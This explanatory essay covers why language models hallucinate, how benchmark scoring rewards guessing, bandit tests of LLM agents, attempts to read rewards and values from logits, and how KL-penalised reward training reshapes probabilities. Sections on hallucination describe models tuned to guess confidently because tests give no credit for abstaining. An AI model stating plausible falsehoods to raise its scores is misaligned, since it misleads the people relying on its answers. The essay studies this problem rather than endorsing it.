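Whether a model should answer a question depends on how answers are scored as well as on the probability that its answer is right. Suppose its best answer has a 30% chance of being right, a correct answer scores 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer also scores 0, guessing has an expected score of 0.3, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer scores −1, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model should abstain.

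If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The break-even point is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and penalty in each test question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, since an error loses 3 points.

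A base model's probability for the words "I don't know" doesn't help with this decision, because it also estimates how often people write those words at such a point. For example, people rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

### Why base models make things up

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

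Their explanation starts with a task that looks easier than writing, which is sorting statements into true and false. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones. A language model can sort them by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The researchers prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that threshold. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so V/E is tiny. Pretraining keeps δ small. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, nothing distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones, and the sorting error rate is close to one half. The bound is then close to 1, so nearly every date the model states for such a person will be false.

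It's easy to build a model that avoids this, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything, or one that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise declines. Such a model never states a falsehood, but it predicts text poorly, because people do state birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that models that predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The later paper adds prompts and the option of abstaining, and restricts the result to base models. Further training can move a model away from the frequencies of text, so that the bound no longer applies.

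One can estimate the number of such errors from the training data. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in it are about a person whose birthday appears only once. A result associated with Alan Turing implies that about 20% of new birthday statements from the same sources would be about people who don't appear in the data at all. A base model that keeps stating birthdays at the usual rate will therefore get at least about 20% of them wrong. This estimate assumes that birthdays follow no pattern. A model can be right about facts that follow a rule, such as sums, even when they aren't in its training data.

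In the birthday example, 1/365 is the right probability for each date when the model has no information, and anyone who saw those probabilities would know not to trust the answer. But sampling and printing a single date hides this uncertainty. Asking several times reveals some of it, as the three different dates for Kalai show.

Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many documents mention it. More mentions help in the same way that more trials helped in estimating success rates, but only if the documents are right. Many documents also repeat popular misconceptions, and Kalai and colleagues point out that base models copy such errors from their training data. Later training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

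Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive that later training because benchmarks reward guessing. They looked at ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions on a test. One abstains on the rest, and the other guesses and gets 10% of those guesses right. The guesser scores 64% and the other model 60%, although the guesser also makes false statements on 36% of the questions. If developers choose their training methods by such scores, they will get models that guess. This second half of the paper is an argument about incentives with no experiment behind it, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

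### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

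| Model | Effort setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | October 2026 | 4% |

All of these models were presumably first trained to predict text, so most of the difference between 4% and 59% probably comes from what their developers did next. Guessing can also change without much change in knowledge. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September, the rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose only modestly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, seems to matter too, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium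 effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% of the questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it answered about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. By comparison, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at the benchmark's launch that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

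The net score subtracts one point for each error, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. The firm's overall ranking of models now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because developers care about the ranking and it now gives models some credit for not guessing when unsure.

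### When the prompt contains the record

So far the frequencies have come from the training data. A prompt can also contain a record of actions and rewards, which gives the model enough information to estimate both action values and action frequencies. The usual test is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. The running example has two arms.

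Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's open Gemma 2 models on bandits whose ten arms the prompt described as coloured buttons. They generated short histories of 2 to 10 random choices with their rewards, repeated the last choice between 0 and 100 times, and measured the probability the model then gave to each button. They sorted the model's choices into "frequent" (the button that appeared most often), "greedy" (the button with the best rewards so far) and "other". They counted a button that was both frequent and greedy as greedy, so a "frequent" choice always had worse rewards so far than some other button in the history.

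The 2-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button 96% of the time, and its confidence in that button rose with more repetitions. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly chose the greedy button. It chose the frequent button only 14% of the time, and its confidence in that button fell as the repetitions increased.

Repetition is sensible for a text predictor, because a log with a hundred greens in a row will probably continue with green. The prompt also ended with "What do you predict next?", which one could take as a request for a forecast, although it began by telling the model to act as a bandit algorithm. The larger model may simply have made better use of that opening description, much as a prompt that mentions a specialist makes B more likely.

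In the first version of their paper, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) concluded that frequency bias is a product of pretraining. In the published version, they add that the small model may just not be capable enough. This caution seems right, since the 27-billion-parameter model also learned by predicting text but showed little of the bias. Both models were also instruction-tuned, so neither result directly measures a base model.

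Being greedy is better than copying the most common action, but a greedy agent never learns the value of a button it hasn't tried. When the models played 50 rounds themselves, the smallest tried only 40% of the ten buttons and the largest tried 65%. With twenty buttons, the largest tried 45%. Making the models try every button once at the start improved their performance a lot, so they could use information about rewards but were bad at collecting it.

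The 27-billion-parameter model also had to follow UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations, but in 64% of those cases it then chose the best button it had already tried. In one response it wrote that the untried buttons had an infinite score, put them off until later and pressed green again. Writing the correct value evidently did not ensure that the model would act on it.

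Further training helped the small model. After reinforcement learning on bandits, it chose the frequent action 67% of the time, down from 96%. In histories with at most ten repetitions, the rate fell from 70% to 35%. Imitating a good demonstrator also worked. Models trained on 32,000 recorded games to predict the UCB algorithm's choices performed about as well as UCB.

Schmied and colleagues repeated the greediness test, but not the frequency test, on two other model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The 96% and 14% figures therefore describe only one family of models from 2024, and today's leading models are far more capable. Two papers from 2026 test related behaviors in other ways.

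In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose between two buttons, X and Y, that gave rewards equally often. People split their choices evenly. The models almost always started with X, and early rewards kept them choosing it. At a temperature of 0, Gemini 2.5 chose X in 61% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 49 points, so in most runs the model must have stayed with one button nearly throughout. This didn't lower its expected reward, because the buttons were equally good. When one button was better, the models chose it somewhat less often than an agent that knew the rewards would have.

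*Semantic Bandits* (2026) used three buttons that each paid a fixed amount, so trying each once was enough to find the best. Changing only the buttons' labels moved the models from nearly the best possible performance to nearly the worst. The associations the models had learned from text outweighed the rewards they received. Those associations are often the reason for using a language model rather than a standard algorithm, since an accurate label is informative before any reward arrives. But if the labels in a test fit the rewards, a high score can't show whether the model relied on the labels or the rewards.

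## Can values be recovered from frequencies?

People usually choose for a reason, so their choices carry some information about which actions are good. Under a strong enough assumption about how people choose, one can calculate differences in value from frequencies without observing any rewards. Several papers since 2024 have used this calculation to argue that a language model's logits are already action values. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether the assumption holds for the people who produced the data.

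### The exponential-choice model

The assumption is that a demonstrator in situation s chooses action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and α is a positive number that measures how noisy the choices are. With values of 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B, such a demonstrator picks B 95% of the time if α is 0.1 and 57% of the time if α is 1. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

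Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = α [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)]

Anyone who knows α can therefore convert differences in log-frequency into differences in value.

The same formula describes an agent that earns a bonus for being unpredictable. Suppose the bonus is α times the entropy of its choices, −Σ p log p, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The agent then maximises Σ p Q − α Σ p log p. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to one, makes Q − α log p the same for every action, so p is proportional to exp(Q/α). The highest total the agent can reach is

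V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

which is the soft value of the situation. It works as a smoothed maximum. For values of 0.4 and 0.7 and an α of 0.1, it is about 0.705, slightly more than the best action's value because of the bonus.

When a language model writes token by token, the soft value of a token is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

where s′ is the text so far with the new token added. For the last token, Q is just the reward. This is the soft Bellman equation. It resembles the Q-learning target, with the smoothed maximum in place of the ordinary one.

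Soft values, unlike ordinary values, include a premium for keeping options open. Suppose α is 1 and every complete answer earns a reward of 0. Three answers begin with the token X and one begins with Y. The ordinary values of X and Y are both 0, but the soft value of X is log 3, or about 1.1, while the soft value of Y is 0. The agent therefore writes X three times in four. Even values recovered perfectly from frequencies would include this premium.

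One can also run the equation backwards to get the reward. Since α log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s),

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Adding this up over a whole answer cancels every V except the first, so the total reward is α times the log-probability of the answer, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. By this reasoning, if one answer to a prompt has a probability of 1% and another has a probability of 0.1%, the first has a reward 2.3α higher.

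Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. A model trained to copy a careful driver can imitate what the driver did on familiar roads, but someone who knew the driver's goals could plan for unfamiliar ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a reward is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy, and that a learner needs a reward to outperform the demonstrator. The first methods, from 2000, searched for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Since 2008, they have mostly been replaced by the exponential-choice model, which allows for mistakes and fits human behaviour better on several datasets.

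### The claim that logits are values

A language model also uses the exponential-choice formula to turn its logits into probabilities, with the logits in place of Q/α. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) concluded that any language model's logits are the optimal soft values for some reward. They also proved that each reward corresponds to exactly one set of soft values when text is generated token by token.

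The researchers tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they had trained with direct preference optimization to summarise Reddit posts. For a model trained under a KL penalty, the implied reward of a token is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. In a summary of a post about a job offer, the researchers changed a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The changed words got low rewards, while the rewards of the other words barely changed. The model had learned which parts of a summary matter from data that only compared whole summaries.

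Rafailov and colleagues also searched for more probable summaries by keeping several candidates at each step. Keeping five raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and won less often. Log-probability was therefore a useful guide to quality in this model only up to a point. The model had also learned from human comparisons, so these results don't show what a model can learn from prediction alone.

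Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) derived the correspondence in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, starting instead from energy-based models. An energy-based model gives each complete answer a score. The answer's probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all possible answers. For real text, that sum has far too many terms to compute. A next-token model avoids it by splitting an answer's probability into a product of token probabilities. The researchers proved that the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same distributions, and that the soft Bellman equation follows from this splitting alone.

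The result answers the common objection that a model trained to predict the next token can't plan ahead. In the example with X and Y, a perfect predictor has to give X a probability of 75%, which already reflects every way the text could continue. But the proof assumes a model flexible enough to fit any function. Blondel and colleagues confirmed that the two kinds of model reach the same loss on tiny synthetic languages, where they could compute the sum exactly. They note that a real model's logits have to represent both the immediate score of a token and the soft value of everything that might follow, which may be hard to learn.

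Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the strongest claim, in *Generalist Reward Models*. They showed that next-token prediction has the same objective as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and concluded that any language model trained this way already contains a general-purpose reward model. On their account, developers could skip collecting human preferences and use the model's log-probabilities as rewards. They acknowledged that answers that are frequent in the training data will get higher rewards.

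Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning and changed the reward to make it more practical. Raw log-probabilities favour short answers, so they subtracted the log-probability that the model had given each token halfway through fine-tuning. The difference measures how much more likely the second half of fine-tuning made each token.

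One test used a math problem in which a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for 5 hours of overtime, or $460 in total. The researchers changed the overtime rate in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. They then fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 demonstrations and trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the extracted reward and the same prompts. The resulting models beat those that had only been fine-tuned in direct comparisons. Fine-tuning datasets are a favourable case for this method because somebody selected the demonstrations for quality.

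### Every policy is optimal for some reward

With the running example's frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the exponential-choice formula puts A ahead by α log 9, or about 2.2α, although B is actually better by 0.3. Every positive α puts A ahead. The true values would fit only if α were about −0.14, which would describe people who choose an action less often the better it is. More data wouldn't help, since a longer record with the same proportions gives the same 2.2α.

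The second group of demonstrators chose B in 800 of 1,000 cases. For this group, the formula puts B ahead by 1.4α, which equals the true difference of 0.3 if α is about 0.22. The method works here, but someone who had only the frequencies would have no reason to trust this group over the first.

The equivalence between logits and soft values doesn't establish which group to trust, because it holds for both. For any policy, we can set the reward for each action to α times the log of its probability. The exponential-choice formula then returns the same policy, so that policy is optimal for that reward. This holds for a chess player who blunders every game as well as for a grandmaster. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the reward corresponding to a language model may not be well-behaved. The proof by Blondel and colleagues requires no assumption about who wrote the text or why.

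Recovering a reward that people care about, rather than just some reward, requires assumptions about the demonstrators. Li and colleagues explicitly assume, for their guarantees, that the demonstrator follows the exponential-choice model for the true reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the assumptions behind the result. That assumption is plausible for checked solutions to maths problems, but much less so for the internet, where people repeat the myth that chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years. Even skilled writers often have aims other than truth. An advertisement may be close to optimal for selling a mattress, and a reward inferred from such advertisements would favour text that sells mattresses.

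Prediction also leaves part of the logits undetermined. Adding 100 to every logit in a situation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't favor either set of logits. If logits were values, the change would mean that the situation had become better by 100α. Comparisons between complete answers to the same prompt are unaffected because the extra terms cancel, but one can't tell from the logits halfway through a solution whether it is going well.

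*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in adapting Q-learning to language models. If the reward is zero everywhere and a KL penalty holds the model to the reference model, the reference model is already the best policy, so training shouldn't change it. But its logits don't satisfy the soft Bellman equation, so ordinary soft Q-learning would change them and could change the policy as a side effect. *ShiQ* rewrites the equation so that the model learns only the difference between the reference logits and the real soft values, and it must learn that difference from rewards.

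### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general limit. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if the observer knows the person's policy perfectly and understands the environment, many pairs of reward and planner fit equally well. Three of them are easy to construct:

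- The person wants nothing in particular, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the worst action.

Someone who always chooses A might prefer it, might choose it out of habit, or might wrongly believe that it succeeds most often. For any reward, there is some planner, meaning a rule that turns rewards into behaviour, that would produce the observed behaviour. A learner that knows nothing about the planner also has no safe policy, because for any policy it follows, some possible reward would make its loss at least half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

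The usual response to such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. The three odd pairs need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of human wants and biases takes more code. Any realistic account also has a counterpart of similar length, in which the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of its reward. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the wrong explanations.

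This part of the argument depends on the programming language, and the paper describes its main propositions as semi-formal. But the three examples are enough to show the weaker point, that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. This ambiguity also differs from those researchers already knew about, such as the fact that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. If a commuter always takes the same road, watching them on a day when the road is closed may show whether they like the road or just want to get to work. But watching people in more situations doesn't necessarily separate their preferences from their mistakes.

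People guess each other's wants every day, often correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. In the running example, it is enough to assume that the decision-makers wanted their cases to succeed. The recorded successes then show that choosing A was usually a mistake.

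The exponential-choice model assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Many human errors don't follow this pattern. Someone who can't resist gambling may lose money every week, yet under the model each visit to the casino would count as further evidence that the visits are worth it.

### Tests of extracted rewards

Li and colleagues tested their extracted reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers and random guessing would score 50%. They used the log-probabilities of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the results with those of reward models trained on preferences. They also asked the same Qwen model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

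| Source of the reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard comparisons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork 8B (trained on preferences) | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron 340B (trained on preferences) | 71.2% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 87.5% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 64.6% |

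The log-probabilities matched trained reward models on average without extra training, which is impressive, but that average depended on a high score in chat. Skywork did better in the other three subjects. In maths and code, where an answer can be fluent and wrong, the log-probabilities were only slightly better than chance. The Qwen model had also received instruction training, so its probabilities no longer reflected only what was common in ordinary text.

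The extracted reward also changed a lot with the prompt. When the prompt described an academic setting, the preferred answer received the higher reward in 77% of academic comparisons. With a prompt about literature and art, it did so in only 32%. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because users could adapt the reward to their needs. But as with the prompt that mentions a specialist, the words at the start determine whose choices the model predicts, so the model doesn't contain one fixed set of preferences to extract.

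In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using log-probabilities from a frozen copy of the model as the reward. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The original model sometimes drifted into nonsense partway through a solution, and the trained one did so less in the example they show. The model probably improved because training made it favour answers to which it already assigned high probability, and in maths those are correct more often than its low-probability answers.

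The same procedure can backfire in the running example. The clone of the first group gives A a probability of 0.9, so the reward extracted from it favours A. A policy that maximises this reward always picks A, which lowers the success rate from 43% to 40%. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful answers that fit the patterns it has learned. They also show that repeating the procedure adds nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward extracted from it.

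Later work has kept the formula but added information about outcomes that the original probabilities lacked. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept that logits can serve as soft values, but argue that the extracted reward measures how likely a step is rather than whether it is logically sound. Their method samples several solutions, keeps those that pass a check, and rewards the model for agreeing with them. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5–14.2% higher than with the plain extracted reward. In *Direct Value Optimization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) also treat the model as a set of soft values, then train it to match values estimated from whether solutions reach the correct answer. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 74.6% to 80.6%.

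### Why probabilities make awkward reward models

Even when the training data contain information about quality, log-probabilities may be a poor way to represent it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit one scores an answer as β times the log of the ratio between the model's probability for that answer and the reference model's. The researchers trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference data and loss.

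The implicit models were usually less accurate on new answers of the same kind, and on paraphrases and translations of the answers. On maths and code, which were new subjects for both kinds of model, they did as well as the explicit models or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way a language model assigns probabilities to particular words. Training that makes "one half" more likely may not make "0.5" more likely, and can make it less likely. An explicit model gives the two similar scores if its network represents them similarly.

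They also ruled out a popular explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new comparisons, against 98.0% for the explicit one, but it never wrote a valid route itself. This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises the probability of a valid route from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, its reward clearly rises, but the model will still almost never write it.

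Other researchers keep values and token probabilities separate. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that developers usually add new output layers to learn values, because the task is so different from predicting tokens. These layers start without any pretrained knowledge. The 2026 survey describes Q-RM, a separate network that learns a value for each token directly from preference data.

### A robot that starts from a clone

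The best practical case for recovering values comes from robotics. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, start with a policy cloned from successful human demonstrations. They assume exponential choice with α equal to 1 and estimate

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a | s) + α × entropy of π in s

Here V(s) is the ordinary average value, not the soft one, and the entropy term makes the estimates average to it. The frequencies give only the differences in value between actions, so the researchers find V(s) by running the cloned policy on the robot and recording the rewards it earns.

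For the clone of the first group, the formula with an α of 0.1 gives A a value of 0.45 and B a value of 0.23. The average is the correct 0.43, but the order is wrong. With an α of 1, B's value would be −1.55, which is impossible when rewards are 0 or 1.

The robot can correct such errors because it keeps learning. At each step, the cloned policy and a new policy each propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value. It scores the clone's proposal with a fixed copy of the original estimates, and the new policy's proposal with a second copy that it keeps updating with real rewards. In most of the simulated tasks, success rose from 50–60% to 80–100%. Real robots practiced jobs such as assembling pipes for one to two hours, and success rose to as much as 3.75 times the clone's rate. The estimates from frequencies mainly give the robot a sensible starting point, so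 that it doesn't damage itself with random movements.

### When recovery works

Recovering values requires demonstrators who pursue the reward of interest and are good at obtaining it. Chess engines come close to this. If an engine chose its moves by the exponential formula with a known α, the log-probabilities of a perfect clone would give the exact differences between the engine's values. Human text mixes choices by different kinds of people, but a prompt can select part of the mixture. In the example where specialists made 100 of the 1,000 choices, A's estimated value is 2.2α higher than B's when all the choices are pooled, but 1.4α lower when only the specialists' choices are counted.

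Recovering values also requires knowing the form of the demonstrators' errors. If it is exponential, a few cases with known rewards are enough to estimate α, which can then be used in cases without recorded rewards. This works only if α is the same across cases. People who are careful with high-stakes decisions and careless with low-stakes ones have a different α for each, so using a single α would exaggerate some differences in value and shrink others.

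Finally, the data must cover the actions and situations in question. An action that nobody took has a log-frequency of minus infinity, so the formula gives it an infinitely low value, however good it is. Rare actions are almost as troublesome, because whether an action appears once or three times in 1,000 cases is largely luck, but the difference changes the inferred value by 1.1α. A neural network's probability for a missing action is again only an extrapolation. Although Clavier and colleagues' method uses rewards, their proof also assumes that the data include everything the reference model might write.

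## How does training on reward change a model's probabilities?

Reward training adds information that frequencies lack about how well each action turned out. The model's new probabilities depend on the rewards, but also on the frequencies it started with, the strength of any KL penalty and how long training ran. Training therefore doesn't turn the probabilities into values, and the probability of B won't generally match its 70% success rate.

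### The policy gradient

Most reward training of language models follows a policy gradient. The model tries an action, and training makes that action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To find the size of the change, write z(a) for the logit of action a and J = Σ p(a) Q(a) for the policy's average reward. Raising z(a) makes a more probable and every other action proportionally less so, and the effect on J is

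∂J/∂z(a) = p(a) × [Q(a) − J] = probability × advantage

The probability p(a) appears because the model learns from the actions it takes, and it takes action a in a share p(a) of its attempts. Frequency therefore still matters, but now it is how often actions occur in the model's own output.

In the running example, the clone of the first group chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. A's advantage is −0.03 and B's is +0.27. Before multiplying by the step size, the expected change is 0.9 × −0.03 = −0.027 for A's logit and 0.1 × 0.27 = +0.027 for B's. The two changes are equal in size because B's advantage is nine times A's in magnitude, but the clone tries B only a ninth as often.

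Suppose B had started with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its advantage would be slightly larger, at 0.3, but the push on its logit would be only 0.00003, about 900 times weaker. With a step size of 1 and exact expected updates, B takes about 23 steps to rise from 10% to 50%, but about 16,700 to reach 50% from 1 in 10,000. Real training uses sampled answers, which would rarely include B. If the model wrote eight answers at a time, B would appear in about one group in 1,250.

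Without a penalty, the updates keep pushing the probability of choosing B toward 100%. B's lead in logits keeps growing, though ever more slowly, long after the policy chooses B almost every time. If B's success rate were 41% instead of 70%, the policy would still end up always choosing B, but it would take longer. The gap between two logits after this kind of training therefore reflects the amount of training as well as the difference in value.

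### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty gives training a definite end point. The policy now maximises

Σ p(a) R(a) − β Σ p(a) log [p(a) / π_ref(a)]

where R(a) is the average reward for a and π_ref is the reference model. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to one, makes R(a) − β log [p(a) / π_ref(a)] the same for every action. The best policy is therefore

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/β)

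This is the exponential-choice formula from the discussion of soft values, with the reference model's probabilities in front. For A and B it becomes

log [π*(B) / π*(A)] = log [π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)] + [R(B) − R(A)] / β

The first term on the right contains only old frequencies and the second only values, and β sets the exchange rate between them. Here is what it gives for the clone, whose odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of A:

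| β | Odds of B multiplied by | B's share | Success rate | B's share if it began at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 13% | 44% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 69% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | about 10¹³ | almost 100% | 70% | almost 100% |

B overtakes A once β falls below about 0.137. B's share of 69% is close to its success rate of 70% only by coincidence. In the bottom right corner, the optimum puts almost all the probability on B even though B started at 1 in 10,000, but policy gradient training would hardly change the probabilities for thousands of steps. The formula gives the end point of perfect training, and real training may stop far short of it.

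Given β and the model's probabilities before and after training, one can recover the difference in value. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of B rise from −2.2 to 0.8, a change of 3.0, and multiplying by β gives the correct difference, 0.3. Rafailov and colleagues used the same subtraction to compute implied rewards for a summarisation model. The trained model's probabilities alone aren't enough, and if training stopped early, the calculated difference is too small.

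β is hard to interpret by itself. With right-or-wrong rewards, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). To reach 90% correct, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of 0.23, a model that starts at 50% needs twice that, and a model that starts at 90% needs no training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of how often the reference model is right.

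### Reward as evidence

The penalised optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. The prior odds are 9 to 1 for A. At β = 0.1, the evidence favours B by a factor of 20, so the posterior odds are 2.2 to 1 for B.

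Korbak and colleagues argue that plain reward maximisation is the wrong goal for a language model, even if the reward is perfect and the model has explored everything, because if a single sentence scores highest, the best policy writes that sentence every time. On the Bayesian view, developers first choose a target distribution and then look for a way to sample from it. They can train the model, or they can leave the reference model unchanged and discard unacceptable outputs, which samples exactly from the target if the reward only accepts or rejects. Korbak and colleagues also observe that reward training without a penalty degrades text, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as reward training with a penalty. They conclude that the good results come from matching the target distribution.

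The analogy is useful but loose, because a developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β, whereas in ordinary statistics the data determine it. The same success rates can favour B by a factor of 1.35 or 10 trillion, depending on β. The 1,000 cases make it almost certain that B is the better action, so a posterior of 69% for B is not the probability that it is better. Korbak and colleagues say their account offers little help in choosing settings and doesn't yet explain why the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

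### Why good answers disappear

A request for a joke or a new molecule has many good answers, and someone who asks again would like a different one. Models trained on reward tend to repeat themselves instead. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces this repetition to the optimum of the training objective itself.

They argue that a small difference in reward can produce a huge difference in probability. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model, one scores 0.1 higher, and β is 0.001 (a common setting, they say), the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable. A reward model's scores for two equally funny jokes could easily differ by 0.1 for no good reason, and the optimal policy would then produce effectively only one of them.

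When two answers earn equal rewards, the value term in the formula is zero, so they keep their original ratio at every β. Suppose a question has two right answers and one wrong one, and the reference model gives them 20%, 10% and 70%. If both right answers earn 1, lowering β toward zero removes the wrong answer but keeps the right ones at 2 to 1, so they end up at about 67% and 33%. If the second answer had started at 1 in 10,000, it would still be rare after training.

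Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every action keeps a probability above zero. This is true but means little in practice, since A's probability in the running example with β = 0.01 is about one in a trillion. GX-Chen and colleagues instead say a model avoids collapse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

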